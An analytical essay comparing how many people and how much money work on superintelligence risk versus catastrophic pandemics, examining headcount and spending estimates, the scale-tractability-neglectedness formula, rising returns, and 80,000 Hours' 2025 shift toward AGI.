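Most work on superintelligence risk does little to reduce pandemic risk, and vice versa. A way to tell whether a model is hiding its goals, for example, does nothing to stop a new strain of influenza. The strongest overlap is in a few kinds of work, such as preventing the misuse of AI in biology, controlling access to synthetic DNA, and building defences that stop any airborne pathogen.

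Even when work on one risk helps a lot with the other, people have to choose between them. Imagine a graduate who has one year to work on either AI control or biosecurity. In AI control, she could do 10 units of good for AI risk and 1 for pandemics. In biosecurity, which needs more people to start and run projects, she could do 8 units for pandemics and 4 for AI risk. If she counted only the direct effects, she would choose AI control, but biosecurity does more good in total, by 12 units to 11.

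## How many people and how much money each risk gets

How much one more person can add to either field depends partly on how much effort it already receives. Published totals for spending on pandemics range from under $100 million a year to about $130 billion, mostly because people disagree about what counts as work on the problem. The totals for AI vary less, but they also depend on what is counted.

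### People working on superintelligence risk

80,000 Hours bases its figure of about 1,000 people on a 2025 count by Stephen McAleese. He found about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety and 500 in other work, such as policy and advocacy. An FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, or the same amount of part-time work. His count for 2022 was 400 in total, though part of the increase may come from organisations that the earlier list missed.

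McAleese searched the web, with some help from Google's Gemini, for organisations that work on AI safety and found about 70 technical ones and almost 50 others. He then used each one's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published research to guess how many people did relevant work. The largest entries include the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 technical staff and 25 others, and the European Union's AI Office, with 50, while several entries are a single person.

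McAleese's count probably misses many staff at AI companies. It includes about 110 people across Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated in March that the people making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. A large airliner carries several hundred passengers, so her estimate could be two or three times McAleese's figure for the companies. But she used "safety" more broadly, to cover things like harm to users' mental health.

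The count also misses university researchers whose groups are not known for AI safety, such as a computer scientist who spends half her time on alignment. Readers said it left out research institutes in China too. McAleese agreed that he had really measured how many people work at AI safety organisations. One reader noticed that he had raised his figures for past years, and suggested that the true technical total might be 50 to 100 per cent higher, or 900 to 1,200 people instead of 600. *Safety Research & Resources*, a reference page, attributes to 80,000 Hours a much broader estimate of "several thousand people", which includes staff at the major AI companies and in universities.

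Other entries are too high. McAleese listed 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but one of the centre's researchers thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant to the most advanced AI. The list also includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which mostly study the harm AI does today.

The guide says that about 1,000 people do research on alignment and control, but nearly half of the people McAleese counted do other work. The 600 people McAleese counted in technical work fit the guide's description better, though the true number may be higher.

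An earlier estimate shows how much the method matters. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, used three sources to put the number at 400, with a 90 per cent chance that it lay between 200 and 1,000.

| Source | Technical FTEs (90% range) | Governance and strategy FTEs (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a database of organisations and their staff | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
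| An estimate by Gavin Leech, adjusted to include relevant academics | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese's 2022 count, slightly adjusted | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |

Hilton combined the three estimates with a geometric mean, which multiplies the three numbers and takes the cube root, so one high figure has less influence than in an ordinary average. This gives about 310 technical FTEs and 110 others. The source compiled with the most effort to include academics has more than twice as many technical researchers as either of the others, which suggests that a list of organisations can miss a large part of the field.

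Hilton left out people whose work helps only indirectly and engineers who build AI systems that safety researchers happen to use. Support staff were estimated separately at perhaps 800, but the 90 per cent range was 2 to 2,357, so that figure is close to a guess.

Hilton also excluded people who were still training, which matters more now because 2,000 to 2,500 people will probably finish AI safety fellowships in 2026. If each fellowship lasts three months, they add 500 to 625 FTEs, or about half of McAleese's total. There does not seem to be a full count for 2026 that settles whether to include them.

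### Money for superintelligence risk

The guide's estimate of $1 billion a year for alignment and control is also rough. 80,000 Hours calls it an upper estimate, meant to be right only to the nearest factor of ten. It covers government money and grants, but not what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

The $1 billion figure can be checked against the headcount. If each of McAleese's 1,100 people costs $300,000 a year, including salary, office and computing, the total is $330 million. Reaching $1 billion would take about three times as many people, or about $900,000 per person. Computing could push spending that high at some organisations, but probably not at a think tank.

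Older totals have similar gaps. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* adds up donations from the main funds associated with effective altruism, but leaves out companies, academic grants and smaller donors. It also warns that its figure for the FTX Future Fund may be too high. The fund's money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, so some promised grants may never have been paid.

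Individual funders are easier to measure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on threats to humanity's future, gave away $34 million in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that about $29 million of this went to AI and $2.6 million to biology. Some of the organisations it funded work on both, so the AI figure could be from $28 million to $31 million. The ratio of 11 to 1 is close to the break-even ratio of 12.5 to 1 that follows from Cotra's estimates of the two risks. But a fund can reasonably favour AI if it thinks other donors already support biosecurity, so its split doesn't show whether funding from all donors is well divided.

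Critics of the field quote a cumulative total instead. In November 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that a well-funded campaign had manufactured public distrust of AI. According to Fortune (2025), he relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech industry culture. She had documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development, and traced much of their money to a few donors, including Jaan Tallinn, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried. She found that these donors had together put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI.

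That is the total the donors had given, so it can't be compared with an annual figure. Spread evenly over five years, for example, $1 billion would be $200 million a year, a fifth of 80,000 Hours' upper estimate. A fair comparison with pandemics would cover the same five years, in which work on catastrophic pandemics would receive $50 billion at $10 billion a year.

### Money for pandemics

*How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* (2024), commissioned by Open Philanthropy, estimates that $130 billion a year is spent globally on preventing disease outbreaks or limiting their effects. The author spent about 40 hours on the project, mostly on foundations, and only about three calculating the global total.

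That calculation starts with the roughly $10 trillion the world spends on health each year. The author assumed that governments spend about 1 per cent of this, or $100 billion, on biosecurity. Foundations add about $1 billion, and companies, universities and partnerships between them make up the rest.

The 1 per cent figure was partly based on a mistake. The author had read a White House request for $88.2 billion as one year's spending, when it covered five. After a reader pointed this out, the author replaced it with an estimate of $24.3 billion for US spending in 2023. The author also added that the $100 billion for all governments was an upper bound, and that the real amount could be half as much or less. If it is half, the global total falls from $130 billion to about $80 billion. 80,000 Hours quotes the $130 billion without saying that it may be too high.

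US spending is better documented. 80,000 Hours puts the country's biodefence budget at $27 billion for 2026. This still covers a broad category, including protection against anthrax, which does not spread from person to person.

The figure for foundations is more reliable, since the author looked at more than 100 of them. The low estimates add up to about $780 million and the high ones to $1.6 billion. The largest are the Wellcome Trust, with about $370 million a year, and the Gates Foundation, with about $330 million. In the corrected breakdown, little money is aimed at the worst pandemics.

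| What foundations pay for | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Rapid vaccine development | 309 |
| Disease surveillance | 205 |
| Research on how pathogens cause disease | 197 |
| Treatments | 142 |
| Resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs | 114 |
| Priorities for the worst pandemics | 38 |
| Everything else | 31 |
| **Total** | **1,036** |

The author built the table by assuming that each foundation divides its money equally between its stated priorities. Another source put spending on drug resistance at $200 million to $230 million, about twice the table's figure, so other rows could be wrong by a similar factor. The row for the worst pandemics is probably more accurate than most, because it covers only a few funders and Open Philanthropy alone gave about $30 million a year.

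However, that row leaves out a lot of useful work. A vaccine method that can be adapted quickly to a new virus may help in the worst pandemic, even if the foundation that paid for it was thinking about influenza. One way to include such work is to count each dollar in proportion to its relevance. Suppose a health ministry spends $100 million as follows:

| Spending | Amount | Relevance to the worst pandemics | Amount counted |
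|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax vaccines | $40 million | 0% | $0 |
| Vaccines for known types of influenza | $40 million | 5% | $2 million |
| Testing wastewater for any new pathogen | $15 million | 50% | $7.5 million |
| Respirators for essential workers | $5 million | 100% | $5 million |
| **Total** | **$100 million** | | **$14.5 million** |

The percentages are judgments. Someone who shares Bostrom's view that ordinary epidemic control also protects against the worst cases might give the influenza vaccines 50 per cent instead of 5. The total would then rise to $32.5 million with no change in the ministry's budget.

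The 2026 guide credits Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher, with a worldwide estimate of this kind, ranging from $1 billion to $10 billion a year. In his own profile of the problem, Lewis put total spending "in the billions" and at about $1 billion after adjusting for relevance. Most of that $1 billion comes from work with other aims that would also help in a global catastrophe. He wrote the profile at the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, so its figures are not recent.

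If the starting point is $130 billion, an adjusted total of $1 billion counts the average dollar as less than one cent, and a total of $10 billion counts it as about eight cents. Both seem possible for a budget that mostly pays for protection against ordinary outbreaks, and it is hard to think of evidence that would favor one over the other.

The smallest figure covers only the measures that seem most effective in the worst cases, which 80,000 Hours thinks probably get less than $100 million a year. The breakdown of foundation spending roughly agrees with this figure. Its author guessed that governments provide most of the money for work specifically on catastrophic biological risk. If so, foundations' $38 million is less than half, and the total is more than $76 million.

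### People working on pandemics

Neither the guide nor 80,000 Hours' profile of pandemics gives a headcount for pandemic work comparable to McAleese's. The profile says only that it is fairly uncommon for people in biosecurity to work specifically on catastrophic risks or engineered pandemics.

The available figures cover only people working full-time on the worst cases. There are fewer than 100 of them according to Snyder-Beattie, and about 160 according to a later recruitment appeal. At $300,000 each, 160 people would cost $48 million a year, which fits with spending of less than $100 million.

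At the same cost per person, $10 billion would employ about 33,000 people and $130 billion about 430,000. The real numbers must be lower, because much of the money buys vaccines and equipment. Many people in public health also spend only part of their time on outbreaks. Counting them as FTEs would require estimating how much of an epidemiologist's year goes to new diseases rather than food poisoning, and how much of that work would help in a catastrophe.

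Few people are training to enter the narrow field of biosecurity. *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding* names the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub as the only organisation its authors know of that is devoted solely to bringing people into the field. Counting trainees would therefore make the AI total much larger but hardly change the biosecurity total.

### What the totals imply for the next dollar

Under logarithmic returns, if both problems are equally tractable and both catastrophes equally bad, then

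good from the next dollar on AI ÷ good from the next dollar on pandemics = (AI risk ÷ pandemic risk) × (pandemic spending ÷ AI spending)

With Cotra's midpoints of 25 per cent for AI and 2 per cent for pandemics, the first bracket is 12.5. If AI gets $1 billion a year and pandemics get $10 billion, the second bracket is 10, and the next dollar does 125 times as much good on AI. The table repeats the calculation for other spending totals and shows where the next dollar does more good.

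| Annual spending on pandemics | AI gets $0.3 billion | AI gets $1 billion | AI gets $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $130 billion (all outbreaks) | AI, 5,400 to 1 | AI, 1,625 to 1 | AI, 540 to 1 |
| $10 billion (high relevance-weighted estimate) | AI, 420 to 1 | AI, 125 to 1 | AI, 42 to 1 |
| $1 billion (low relevance-weighted estimate) | AI, 42 to 1 | AI, 12.5 to 1 | AI, 4.2 to 1 |
| $0.1 billion (upper limit for the most targeted work) | AI, 4.2 to 1 | AI, 1.25 to 1 | Pandemics, 2.4 to 1 |
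| $0.04 billion (foundations' worst-case priorities) | AI, 1.7 to 1 | Pandemics, 2 to 1 | Pandemics, 6 to 1 |

The first column uses the rough cost of employing the people McAleese counted. The last column shows the result if companies' own safety spending and other uncounted money brought the annual total to $3 billion.

The comparison depends far more on the choice of pandemic spending total than on the exact risks. Across Cotra's ranges, the ratio of the two risks varies by a factor of only 4.5, while the spending figures in the first column of the table differ by a factor of more than 3,000. Two people who agree with all of Cotra's estimates but use different spending figures can therefore disagree about whether the next dollar does slightly more good on pandemics or 1,600 times as much good on AI.

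### Counting both fields by the same rule

Many of these combinations measure the scale of one problem and the neglectedness of another, the mistake that 80,000 Hours warns against. The 1,625 to 1 result includes only alignment and control in AI spending, but pandemic spending includes every dollar spent on any outbreak. The scale of pandemics is then based only on the 2 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe, although most of the $130 billion was meant for other things, such as preventing influenza deaths and containing Ebola.

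The same mistake can favour pandemics. The $0.1 billion figure covers only the biosecurity work that seems most effective, while the $1 billion for AI covers any grant or government programme on alignment and control, whether or not it is likely to help. By the biosecurity standard, only a tenth of the AI money might count. AI would then also get $0.1 billion, and the comparison for the next dollar would favour AI by 12.5 to 1 instead of 1.25 to 1.

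Headcounts have the same problem. With 1,100 people on AI and 160 on the worst pandemics, the next person does 1.8 times as much good on AI as on pandemics. But the 160 work on the worst cases full time, while the 1,100 include people who study bias or advise on general AI policy. Counting only the 600 technical staff raises the ratio to 3.3, although this leaves out policy work that does address loss of control. Adding uncounted academics and company staff would lower the ratio, to exactly 1 if 2,000 people work on superintelligence risk.

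The most defensible comparisons use either relevance-weighted totals for both problems or only the most targeted work on both. Lewis's range implies that biosecurity gets 12.5 to 125 times as much relevant money as AI if all of the $1 billion for AI is relevant, and the ratio is higher if some of it is not. The comparison of targeted work is less certain, because nobody has sorted AI projects the way Snyder-Beattie's team has sorted biosecurity projects. If the two problems are equally tractable, both methods probably favour AI. On the headcounts, though, AI's lead is small enough that biosecurity would overtake it if biosecurity work were two or three times as tractable.

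Annual figures also leave out past work, which uses up opportunities too, so the formula should ideally use everything a field has ever spent. Governments have paid for disease control for generations, while almost all spending on AI alignment is recent. Using cumulative totals would therefore increase AI's advantage when pandemic spending is counted broadly. It would make less difference when comparing only targeted work, since both fields are young.

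Spending in a small field can also change quickly. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that enough reusable respirators for essential workers worldwide would cost about $50 billion over 20 years, or $2.5 billion a year. If governments bought them, targeted spending on pandemics would rise from $0.1 billion to $2.6 billion a year, and AI's advantage for the next dollar would rise from 1.25:1 to more than 30:1. That would be a good reason to spend the next dollar on AI, but it wouldn't make buying the respirators a mistake.

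## Whether a small field means more good from the next person

Every ratio calculated so far for the next dollar or the next person is based on the assumption that returns are logarithmic, so doubling the size of a field halves what a newcomer achieves. If returns aren't logarithmic, a newcomer might achieve less in a field of 160 people than in one of 1,100.

### Returns that rise before they fall

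A new field can spend years on work that does no direct good. According to *A cause can be too neglected*, newcomers have to build knowledge from scratch with nobody to train them, and win support for a problem most people have never heard of. The author once thought it was purely an advantage that almost nobody worked on baitfish suffering, but later saw a disadvantage too.

Returns can also keep rising in an established field. Feng gives the example of solar power, where more investment made costs fall faster and encouraged changes in related industries that helped solar spread. Large orders might similarly make respirators cheaper. *Neglectedness is overrated* argues that in politics, each extra protester can make a demonstration more powerful and attract more allies.

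Competition pushes companies to grow out of this stage, because a firm whose costs fall as it expands can undercut its rivals and keep expanding until its costs stop falling. Charities face less of this pressure, because many donors do not move their money to whichever charity achieves the most with it. A charity or a whole field could therefore stay too small for a long time.

An invented curve shows how much this could matter. Let *R* be the number of people in a field, and suppose that

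progress = *R*² ÷ (*R*² + 1,000²)

Progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again.

| People already in the field | Share of the problem solved | Further share solved by the next person |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.002% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.020% |
| 600 | 26% | 0.065% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.050% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 0.006% |

The 601st person adds over three times as much as the 101st, and about eleven times as much as the 3,001st. Under logarithmic returns, the 101st person would add six times as much as the 601st, so someone who assumed logarithmic returns here would get the comparison between those two wrong by a factor of about 20.

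The formula of scale, tractability and neglectedness still holds on this curve, but tractability now varies with the size of the field. Doubling the field from 100 people to 200 solves another 3 per cent of the problem, while doubling it from 600 to 1,200 solves another 33 per cent.

Rising returns also change how a group should divide itself between problems. Suppose two equally important problems both follow this curve, each has 100 people, and 500 recruits are about to join. If the recruits split evenly, each problem ends up 11 per cent solved. If they all choose the same one, it reaches 26 per cent and the other stays at 1 per cent, which is better overall. But no recruit can produce this result alone, so they need a way to coordinate, such as pledges that take effect only when enough others have signed.

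80,000 Hours accepts in *How to choose which world problem to focus on* that returns to additional work can rise when fewer than about 100 people work on an issue, but it expects them to fall in broad areas. For example, childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa could have saved a life for about $300 in the 2000s, whereas the cheapest programmes open to donors today cost about $3,000 per life saved. 80,000 Hours is unsure whether returns rise even in tiny fields, since the first people to work on a problem also find out whether it deserves more effort.

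The guide also cites research showing that finding new ideas in farming, medicine and computer chips takes more and more researchers. That evidence is harder to interpret. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but a doubling now adds roughly a million times as many transistors. Each researcher therefore adds a smaller percentage but a far larger number, and it is not obvious which measure better indicates how much another researcher would reduce a risk.

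For AI and pandemics, the answer depends on where the curve peaks. On the curve above, the next person's contribution is largest at about 577 people. A newcomer would solve about 50% more in a field of 1,100, roughly McAleese's count for AI safety, than in a field of 160, the higher figure for people working full time on the worst pandemics. Replacing 1,000 with 173 in the equation moves the peak to 100 people, and the newcomer would then solve about 70 times as much in the field of 160 as in the field of 1,100. Nobody has measured the curve for either problem. Both fields can borrow knowledge and staff from larger ones, such as public health and computer science, so an early peak seems more likely than a late one.

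### Problems that pay off only when someone finishes

Work on some problems does almost no good until the problem is fully solved. A half-developed vaccine protects nobody, and a superintelligent system that its makers nearly control might be as dangerous as one they don't control at all. If such a problem takes exactly 5,000 person-years to solve, each year is equally necessary, so the early ones are worth no more than the late ones.

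The best reply is that nobody knows in advance how much work the problem will take. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* shows that this uncertainty gives extra work some value even when a partial solution is worthless. Suppose the effort required could be anything from 100 to 100,000 person-years, with each tenfold range equally likely. If other people will do 1,000 person-years of work, ten more raise the chance of success by 0.14 percentage points. If others will do 10,000, ten more raise it by only 0.014 points, a tenth as much, just as under logarithmic returns.

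A small field means more good from the next person only if existing effort is already within the range that could solve the problem. If a problem needs at least 100 person-years of work, ten achieve nothing by themselves.

The reply also applies to politics. A bill that falls one vote short changes nothing, but campaigners rarely know which vote will decide it, so persuading any one legislator has some expected value.

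### When other people have good reason to stay away

Suppose 1,100 people share the same goals, judge well, and can each work on either of two problems. The next person does 1,000 ÷ *N* units of good on the first problem and 100 ÷ *N* on the second, where *N* is the number of people already working on that problem. People will keep choosing the better option until 1,000 work on the first and 100 on the second. A newcomer would then do one unit of good on either, so she has no reason to choose the second even though it is ten times as neglected. If nobody works on a third problem, that is probably because even the first person to do so would do less than one unit of good.

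Neglect can mislead even someone who has tried to estimate scale and tractability for herself. Let *v* be the value she can see in a problem and *u* the part that only other people know about. The good she would do is

(*v* + *u*) ÷ *N*

With *v* at 100 and ten people in the field, she expects to do 10 units of good. But if experts have stayed away because they know that *u* is −90, she will do only 1. She can't observe *u*, but the small number of people working on the problem is some evidence that *u* is negative.

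Other people do not always judge well. Of 76 listed UK-based animal charities, only four seemed to focus on factory farming, though it affects far more animals than most of the subjects the others chose. A careful newcomer might do a lot of good even in a crowded field by showing the people already there that better projects exist.

The reason a field is small is therefore more useful to know than its size. Besides society's disregard for future generations, 80,000 Hours suggests several reasons that have little to do with how much good a newcomer could do. People respond to victims they can picture, and in 1987 they gave over $700,000 for a girl who fell into a well in Texas. They also tend to wait until after an earthquake to buy earthquake insurance. Superintelligence and a civilisation-ending engineered pandemic are both unfamiliar dangers that threaten future generations.

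These reasons help explain why the world spends little on either risk, but not why it spends more on one than the other. A donor who cares about future generations has the same reason to support both. If large grantmakers with this outlook judge well, they will already have moved money until the next dollar does about as much good in either field. In that case, neglect is decent evidence that both problems should take priority over most other causes, but much weaker evidence about which of the two should come first.

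A grantmaker can probably change next year's budget faster than a researcher can change profession, so Cotra could be right that too few generalists work on biosecurity even if donors have divided their money well. COVID-19 made pandemics a familiar danger, which may leave AI more neglected than it should be, though few people have experienced a pandemic that threatens civilisation.

### Mistakes in applying the formula

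Estimates for other fields can just as easily have the mismatch between scale and effort that distorted some of the spending comparisons. Someone might count all the benefits of wiser governments but only the few people who say they work on "institutional decision-making", leaving out the auditors, journalists and civil servants who were already trying to make governments wiser.

One way to avoid it is to count only the harm that the newcomer's kind of work could prevent. Technical alignment research cannot help much if a company ignores it. If 40 per cent of a 25 per cent risk from AI came from such companies, the research could address at most the other 15 percentage points. Similarly, respirators do nothing against a pathogen that spreads through food.

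Defining a problem more broadly can inflate its score even if the work stays the same. Suppose a charity plans to vaccinate 100 people, and someone expands the problem to include 100,000 unvaccinated people in a war zone whom the charity can't reach. The scale is now about 1,000 times as large, and the problem is just as neglected. If the evaluator assumes that tractability can fall by at most a factor of 100, the project looks ten times as good as before, even though the next dollar still goes to the original 100 people. The same thing can happen when "making superintelligence go well" includes deciding how humanity should use distant galaxies, a decision nobody today knows how to influence.

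Defining a problem narrowly can also distort the result. If helping one poor person who receives no aid counts as a separate problem, that problem has no resources. The first dollar given to her is then an infinite percentage increase, although it does no more good than a dollar given to her equally poor neighbour. 80,000 Hours deals with such cases by assuming that at least $1 million already goes to any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

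A field can also receive more effort than it appears to. Much of the progress on ageing comes from general medical research, so counting only institutes devoted to ageing makes the subject look almost untouched. 80,000 Hours counts only work aimed directly at ageing but gives the problem a lower tractability score, reasoning that doubling a small part of the total effort will not achieve much. Earlier researchers may also have tried the obvious ideas and given up.

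Figures from a single year or country may not be representative. In 2020, work on pandemics would have looked unusually crowded because governments were fighting COVID-19. Spending on AI safety has grown quickly, so an old figure makes it look more neglected than it is.

An evaluator can also count neglect more than once. She may rate a problem as large because nobody has dealt with it, and as tractable because nobody has tried the best ideas, and then add points for neglectedness. To avoid this, she can ask how tractable the problem is compared with others that get the same amount of attention.

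Finally, errors in the three factors multiply, so overestimating each one threefold makes the result 27 times too high. Enthusiasm for a cause could easily inflate all three, so recalculating the estimate with a sceptic's numbers for every factor is a better check than changing one at a time.

### People are not interchangeable

The formula treats the next person as an average recruit. According to 80,000 Hours, the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. Differences this large can easily outweigh a difference in field size. The headcounts favoured AI by only about 1.8 to 1, so a graduate who would be twice as effective in biosecurity would do more good there.

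She may misjudge her own abilities, though. 80,000 Hours warns that people tend to stick with what they have already done and underestimate how interested and skilled they could become in something new. Donors can mostly ignore this issue because a dollar is worth the same whoever gives it.

A field can also have plenty of people overall but too few in a particular role. Suppose 20 experienced researchers can each supervise five beginners, and all 100 places are full. Another supervisor would make room for five more beginners, but another beginner would add very little. Someone who knew only the size of the field could not tell which it needed.

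AI safety may be short of supervisors. It has about one fellow in training at any time for every technical researcher McAleese counted, and many of those researchers will not be supervising anyone. Biosecurity may instead be short of founders.

Money and people can also limit each other. Economists often combine two such inputs with an equation like

effective effort = √(money × people)

If progress is proportional to effective effort, quadrupling a field's money doubles what the next person adds. If progress instead grows with the logarithm of effective effort, the extra money doesn't change what the next person adds, because the richer field has also used up more of its best opportunities. The next person's contribution then depends only on how many people already work in the field, and the next dollar's contribution depends only on how much money the field already has. A graduate should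 therefore compare headcounts and a donor should compare budgets, even if this leads them to different problems.

For large groups that can coordinate, 80,000 Hours advises spreading across several problems, deciding which ones need more people, and letting each member do what they are best at compared with the others. A biologist and a programmer who agree completely about the risks could then sensibly choose different problems.

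### Deadlines and money still to come

How much past work matters depends on how long it lasts. 80,000 Hours points out that malaria nets last about two years, so a donor should look at what others are spending on nets over roughly the same period. A vaccine only has to be invented once, so all past research on it counts. AI and pandemic work both include some work that lasts and some that doesn't. A new way to detect hidden goals in a model might be useful for years, while a test written for one model might be obsolete within months.

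Slow projects lose much of their value if the danger may arrive before they finish. Suppose a ten-year research programme has a 60 per cent chance of coming too late, while a two-year project has a 10 per cent chance. The programme would have to be more than twice as valuable as the project, if finished in time, to be the better choice. This favours respirators over a new kind of vaccine, and safety tests for today's AI models over a complete theory of how models form goals. It also lowers the value of careers that require long training.

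But people who join a field early can influence how later money is spent. If spending on AI control grew to $10 billion a year, someone whose early research made that spending 0.1 per cent more effective would add the equivalent of $10 million a year. Early work on standards could similarly improve a large government order for respirators.

But growth can also make early work less important. If thousands of researchers will soon join a field anyway, a newcomer's ordinary results may only arrive a little sooner because of her. The same is true if AI will soon do her tasks cheaply. She therefore has to consider what will happen in the next few years if she stays away, and she can't learn that from a count of the people working today.

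### Estimating the impact directly

Critics of the formula also argue that it is redundant, because anyone who knows all three factors already knows the answer. Cotton-Barratt's reply that the parts can be easier to judge than the whole still applies.

The alternative is to pick a specific project and estimate how much risk it would remove if it worked, how likely it is to work, and how much work it would take. Suppose ten people spend two years trying to persuade a government to buy respirators. They have a one in five chance of success, and success would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.12 percentage points. The expected reduction is 0.024 percentage points, or 0.0012 for each of the 20 person-years.

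These numbers are invented, but manufacturers and officials could help improve them, and nobody has to decide how many people worldwide work on pandemics. A full comparison would also have to include the cost of the respirators, since the government could have spent that money on something else.

Direct estimates work best when people already know roughly what a project would achieve. 80,000 Hours notes that such estimates are extremely hard to make for political advocacy, original research and any field with no well-studied solutions. Much of the work on controlling superintelligence is of these kinds. Someone who trusted only direct estimates might choose respirators just because their effects are easier to predict.

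### Significance, persistence and contingency

The figure of 0.12 percentage points in the respirator example already includes an assumption about what would happen without the team. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) separates that assumption from the rest. Significance is the average value of a state of affairs per unit of time, and persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is the extent to which it depends on a particular choice, rather than being likely to come about anyway.

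*Visualizations of the significance persistence contingency* illustrates persistence with a city that can pay for snow or stone sculptures. The stone ones may be less pretty, but they will last past winter.

The table applies the same idea to respirators and to a law that requires a new safety test for AI models, again with invented numbers.

| | Respirator stockpile | AI safety test |
|---|---|---|
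| Significance: risk removed each year | 0.02 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |
| Persistence | 10 years | 4 years |
| Contingency: share of that time when it would not otherwise exist | 60% | 25% |
| Risk removed because of the team | 0.12 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |

The test removes five times as much risk a year as the stockpile, but it soon becomes obsolete, and companies would have adopted it after a year even without the law. The stockpile does slightly more good overall because it lasts longer and the government would have taken six years to buy it without the team. If companies would have taken two years to adopt the test, the test would do more good.

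People using the framework have to state how much would have happened anyway, which a headcount does not show. But it measures only the value of the result. A graduate choosing a career would still need to estimate her chance of bringing that result about and how long it would take. MacAskill and colleagues present the framework mainly as a way to estimate the value of an event compared with what would otherwise have happened. They say other methods may suit some decisions better, and explain how to combine theirs with scale, tractability and neglectedness.

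They also offer a replacement for neglectedness, called leverage. It is the progress from the next unit of work divided by the average progress per unit over all the work needed to solve the problem or reach a chosen goal. On the curve from earlier, solving 90 per cent of the problem takes 3,000 people, an average of 0.03 per cent each. With that goal, leverage is about 0.7 for person 101, 2.2 for person 601 and 0.2 for person 3,001. Leverage therefore works whether returns are rising or falling. But calculating it for AI or pandemics requires knowing how much work each problem needs and how much the next person would achieve.

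## Whether careers and money have moved from one risk to the other

AI work has displaced pandemic work only if pandemic work would have more people or money today had AI work not grown. The clearest evidence would be a fall in pandemic staff or budgets, with good reason to think that the growth of AI work caused it. If a health ministry cuts its vaccine budget to reduce its debts, AI work did not cause the cut, even if spending on AI rises in the same year.

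When total funding is growing, a fall in the share that goes to pandemics does not prove that AI has displaced them. Suppose a foundation gives $50 million to each problem, and a few years later gives $300 million to AI and $100 million to pandemics. The share for pandemics has fallen from a half to a quarter, but the amount has doubled. AI has displaced pandemic funding only if the foundation would have given pandemics more than $100 million had its AI giving stayed at $50 million.

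| Pandemic giving if AI giving had not grown | Effect of the extra $250 million for AI | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| $150 million | Pandemics lose $50 million | 0.2 |
| $100 million | None | 0 |
| $60 million | Pandemics gain $40 million | −0.16 |

Here *d* is the number of dollars that pandemic work loses for each extra dollar that AI work gains. Nobody can look up the figures in the first column. The best substitute evidence comes from budgets with a fixed total, where any gain for AI must come out of something else, and from statements by the people in charge about what they gave up.

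### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it had also researched and promoted careers in many other fields.

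It thought AGI might well arrive by 2030, and that there was only a short time to influence it before laws and norms became fixed. It also had too few researchers and writers to cover AI safety well alongside everything else. Early in 2026 it changed its wording from "by 2030" to "within the next decade". It now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period more than a 50% chance.

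The organisation said it would do "little to no investigation" of careers unrelated to AI and would probably publish no new articles on unrelated topics for the foreseeable future. It would also do less to build up effective altruism. Older articles stay online, though it may promote them less. The job board still lists other jobs, but they must meet a higher standard. The career advisers were already prioritising people interested in AI.

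Biosecurity remained partly exempt from 80,000 Hours' focus on AI. The organization chooses work by how much it would help AI go better, not by how closely it relates to AI. An article on AI-designed viruses easily qualifies, while one on natural influenza probably doesn't.

One reader of the original announcement would have preferred a separate organisation for AI, with at least a small version of the old 80,000 Hours continuing under its own name. She argued that newer groups could not quickly replace thirteen years of refinement and trust. She added that if AI might transform the world within five years, people who work on nuclear weapons and pandemics need to be at their most effective now, whether or not they believe the forecast.

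A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a second website and might still build one, but that the main decision was how to use its existing staff and website. They called work on nuclear and biological risks "really important" and pointed out that the team had recently updated its articles on both. They also conceded that a narrower focus might lose some of the usual audience, which could even reduce the organisation's effect on AI.

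At 80,000 Hours, AI has displaced other fields in the organisation's own research and writing. It has a limited number of writers, and it moved them towards AI, accepting that other fields would "be more neglected" as a result. The trade-off is much smaller on its job board, where adding a biosecurity vacancy barely slows the search for AI vacancies.

It is much less clear whether the decision has taken people out of biosecurity. 80,000 Hours published its interview with Snyder-Beattie later in 2025, and it still ranks engineered pandemics almost level with AI in its 2026 guide. The two estimates of full-time staff in the narrow field, fewer than 100 and later about 160, do not show a fall either, though different people made them and may have counted differently.

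The harm would also take time to appear. A medical student who came to the site with no particular cause in mind might once have browsed its list of problems and ended up in biosecurity five years later. If fewer students do that now, the shortfall will show around 2030. Even a small loss could matter, since five recruits a year is about 3 per cent of a field of 160 people. The same five would add less than half a per cent to the 1,100 people McAleese counted in AI safety.

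Surveys could help, but the one behind Grimm's argument dates from 2019, so it can't show the effect of a decision made in 2025. Even if a new survey found a higher share of people working on AI, it wouldn't show whether the extra people came from biosecurity, from software companies or straight from university. It would be more useful to ask people who recently started working on AI what they would be doing otherwise.

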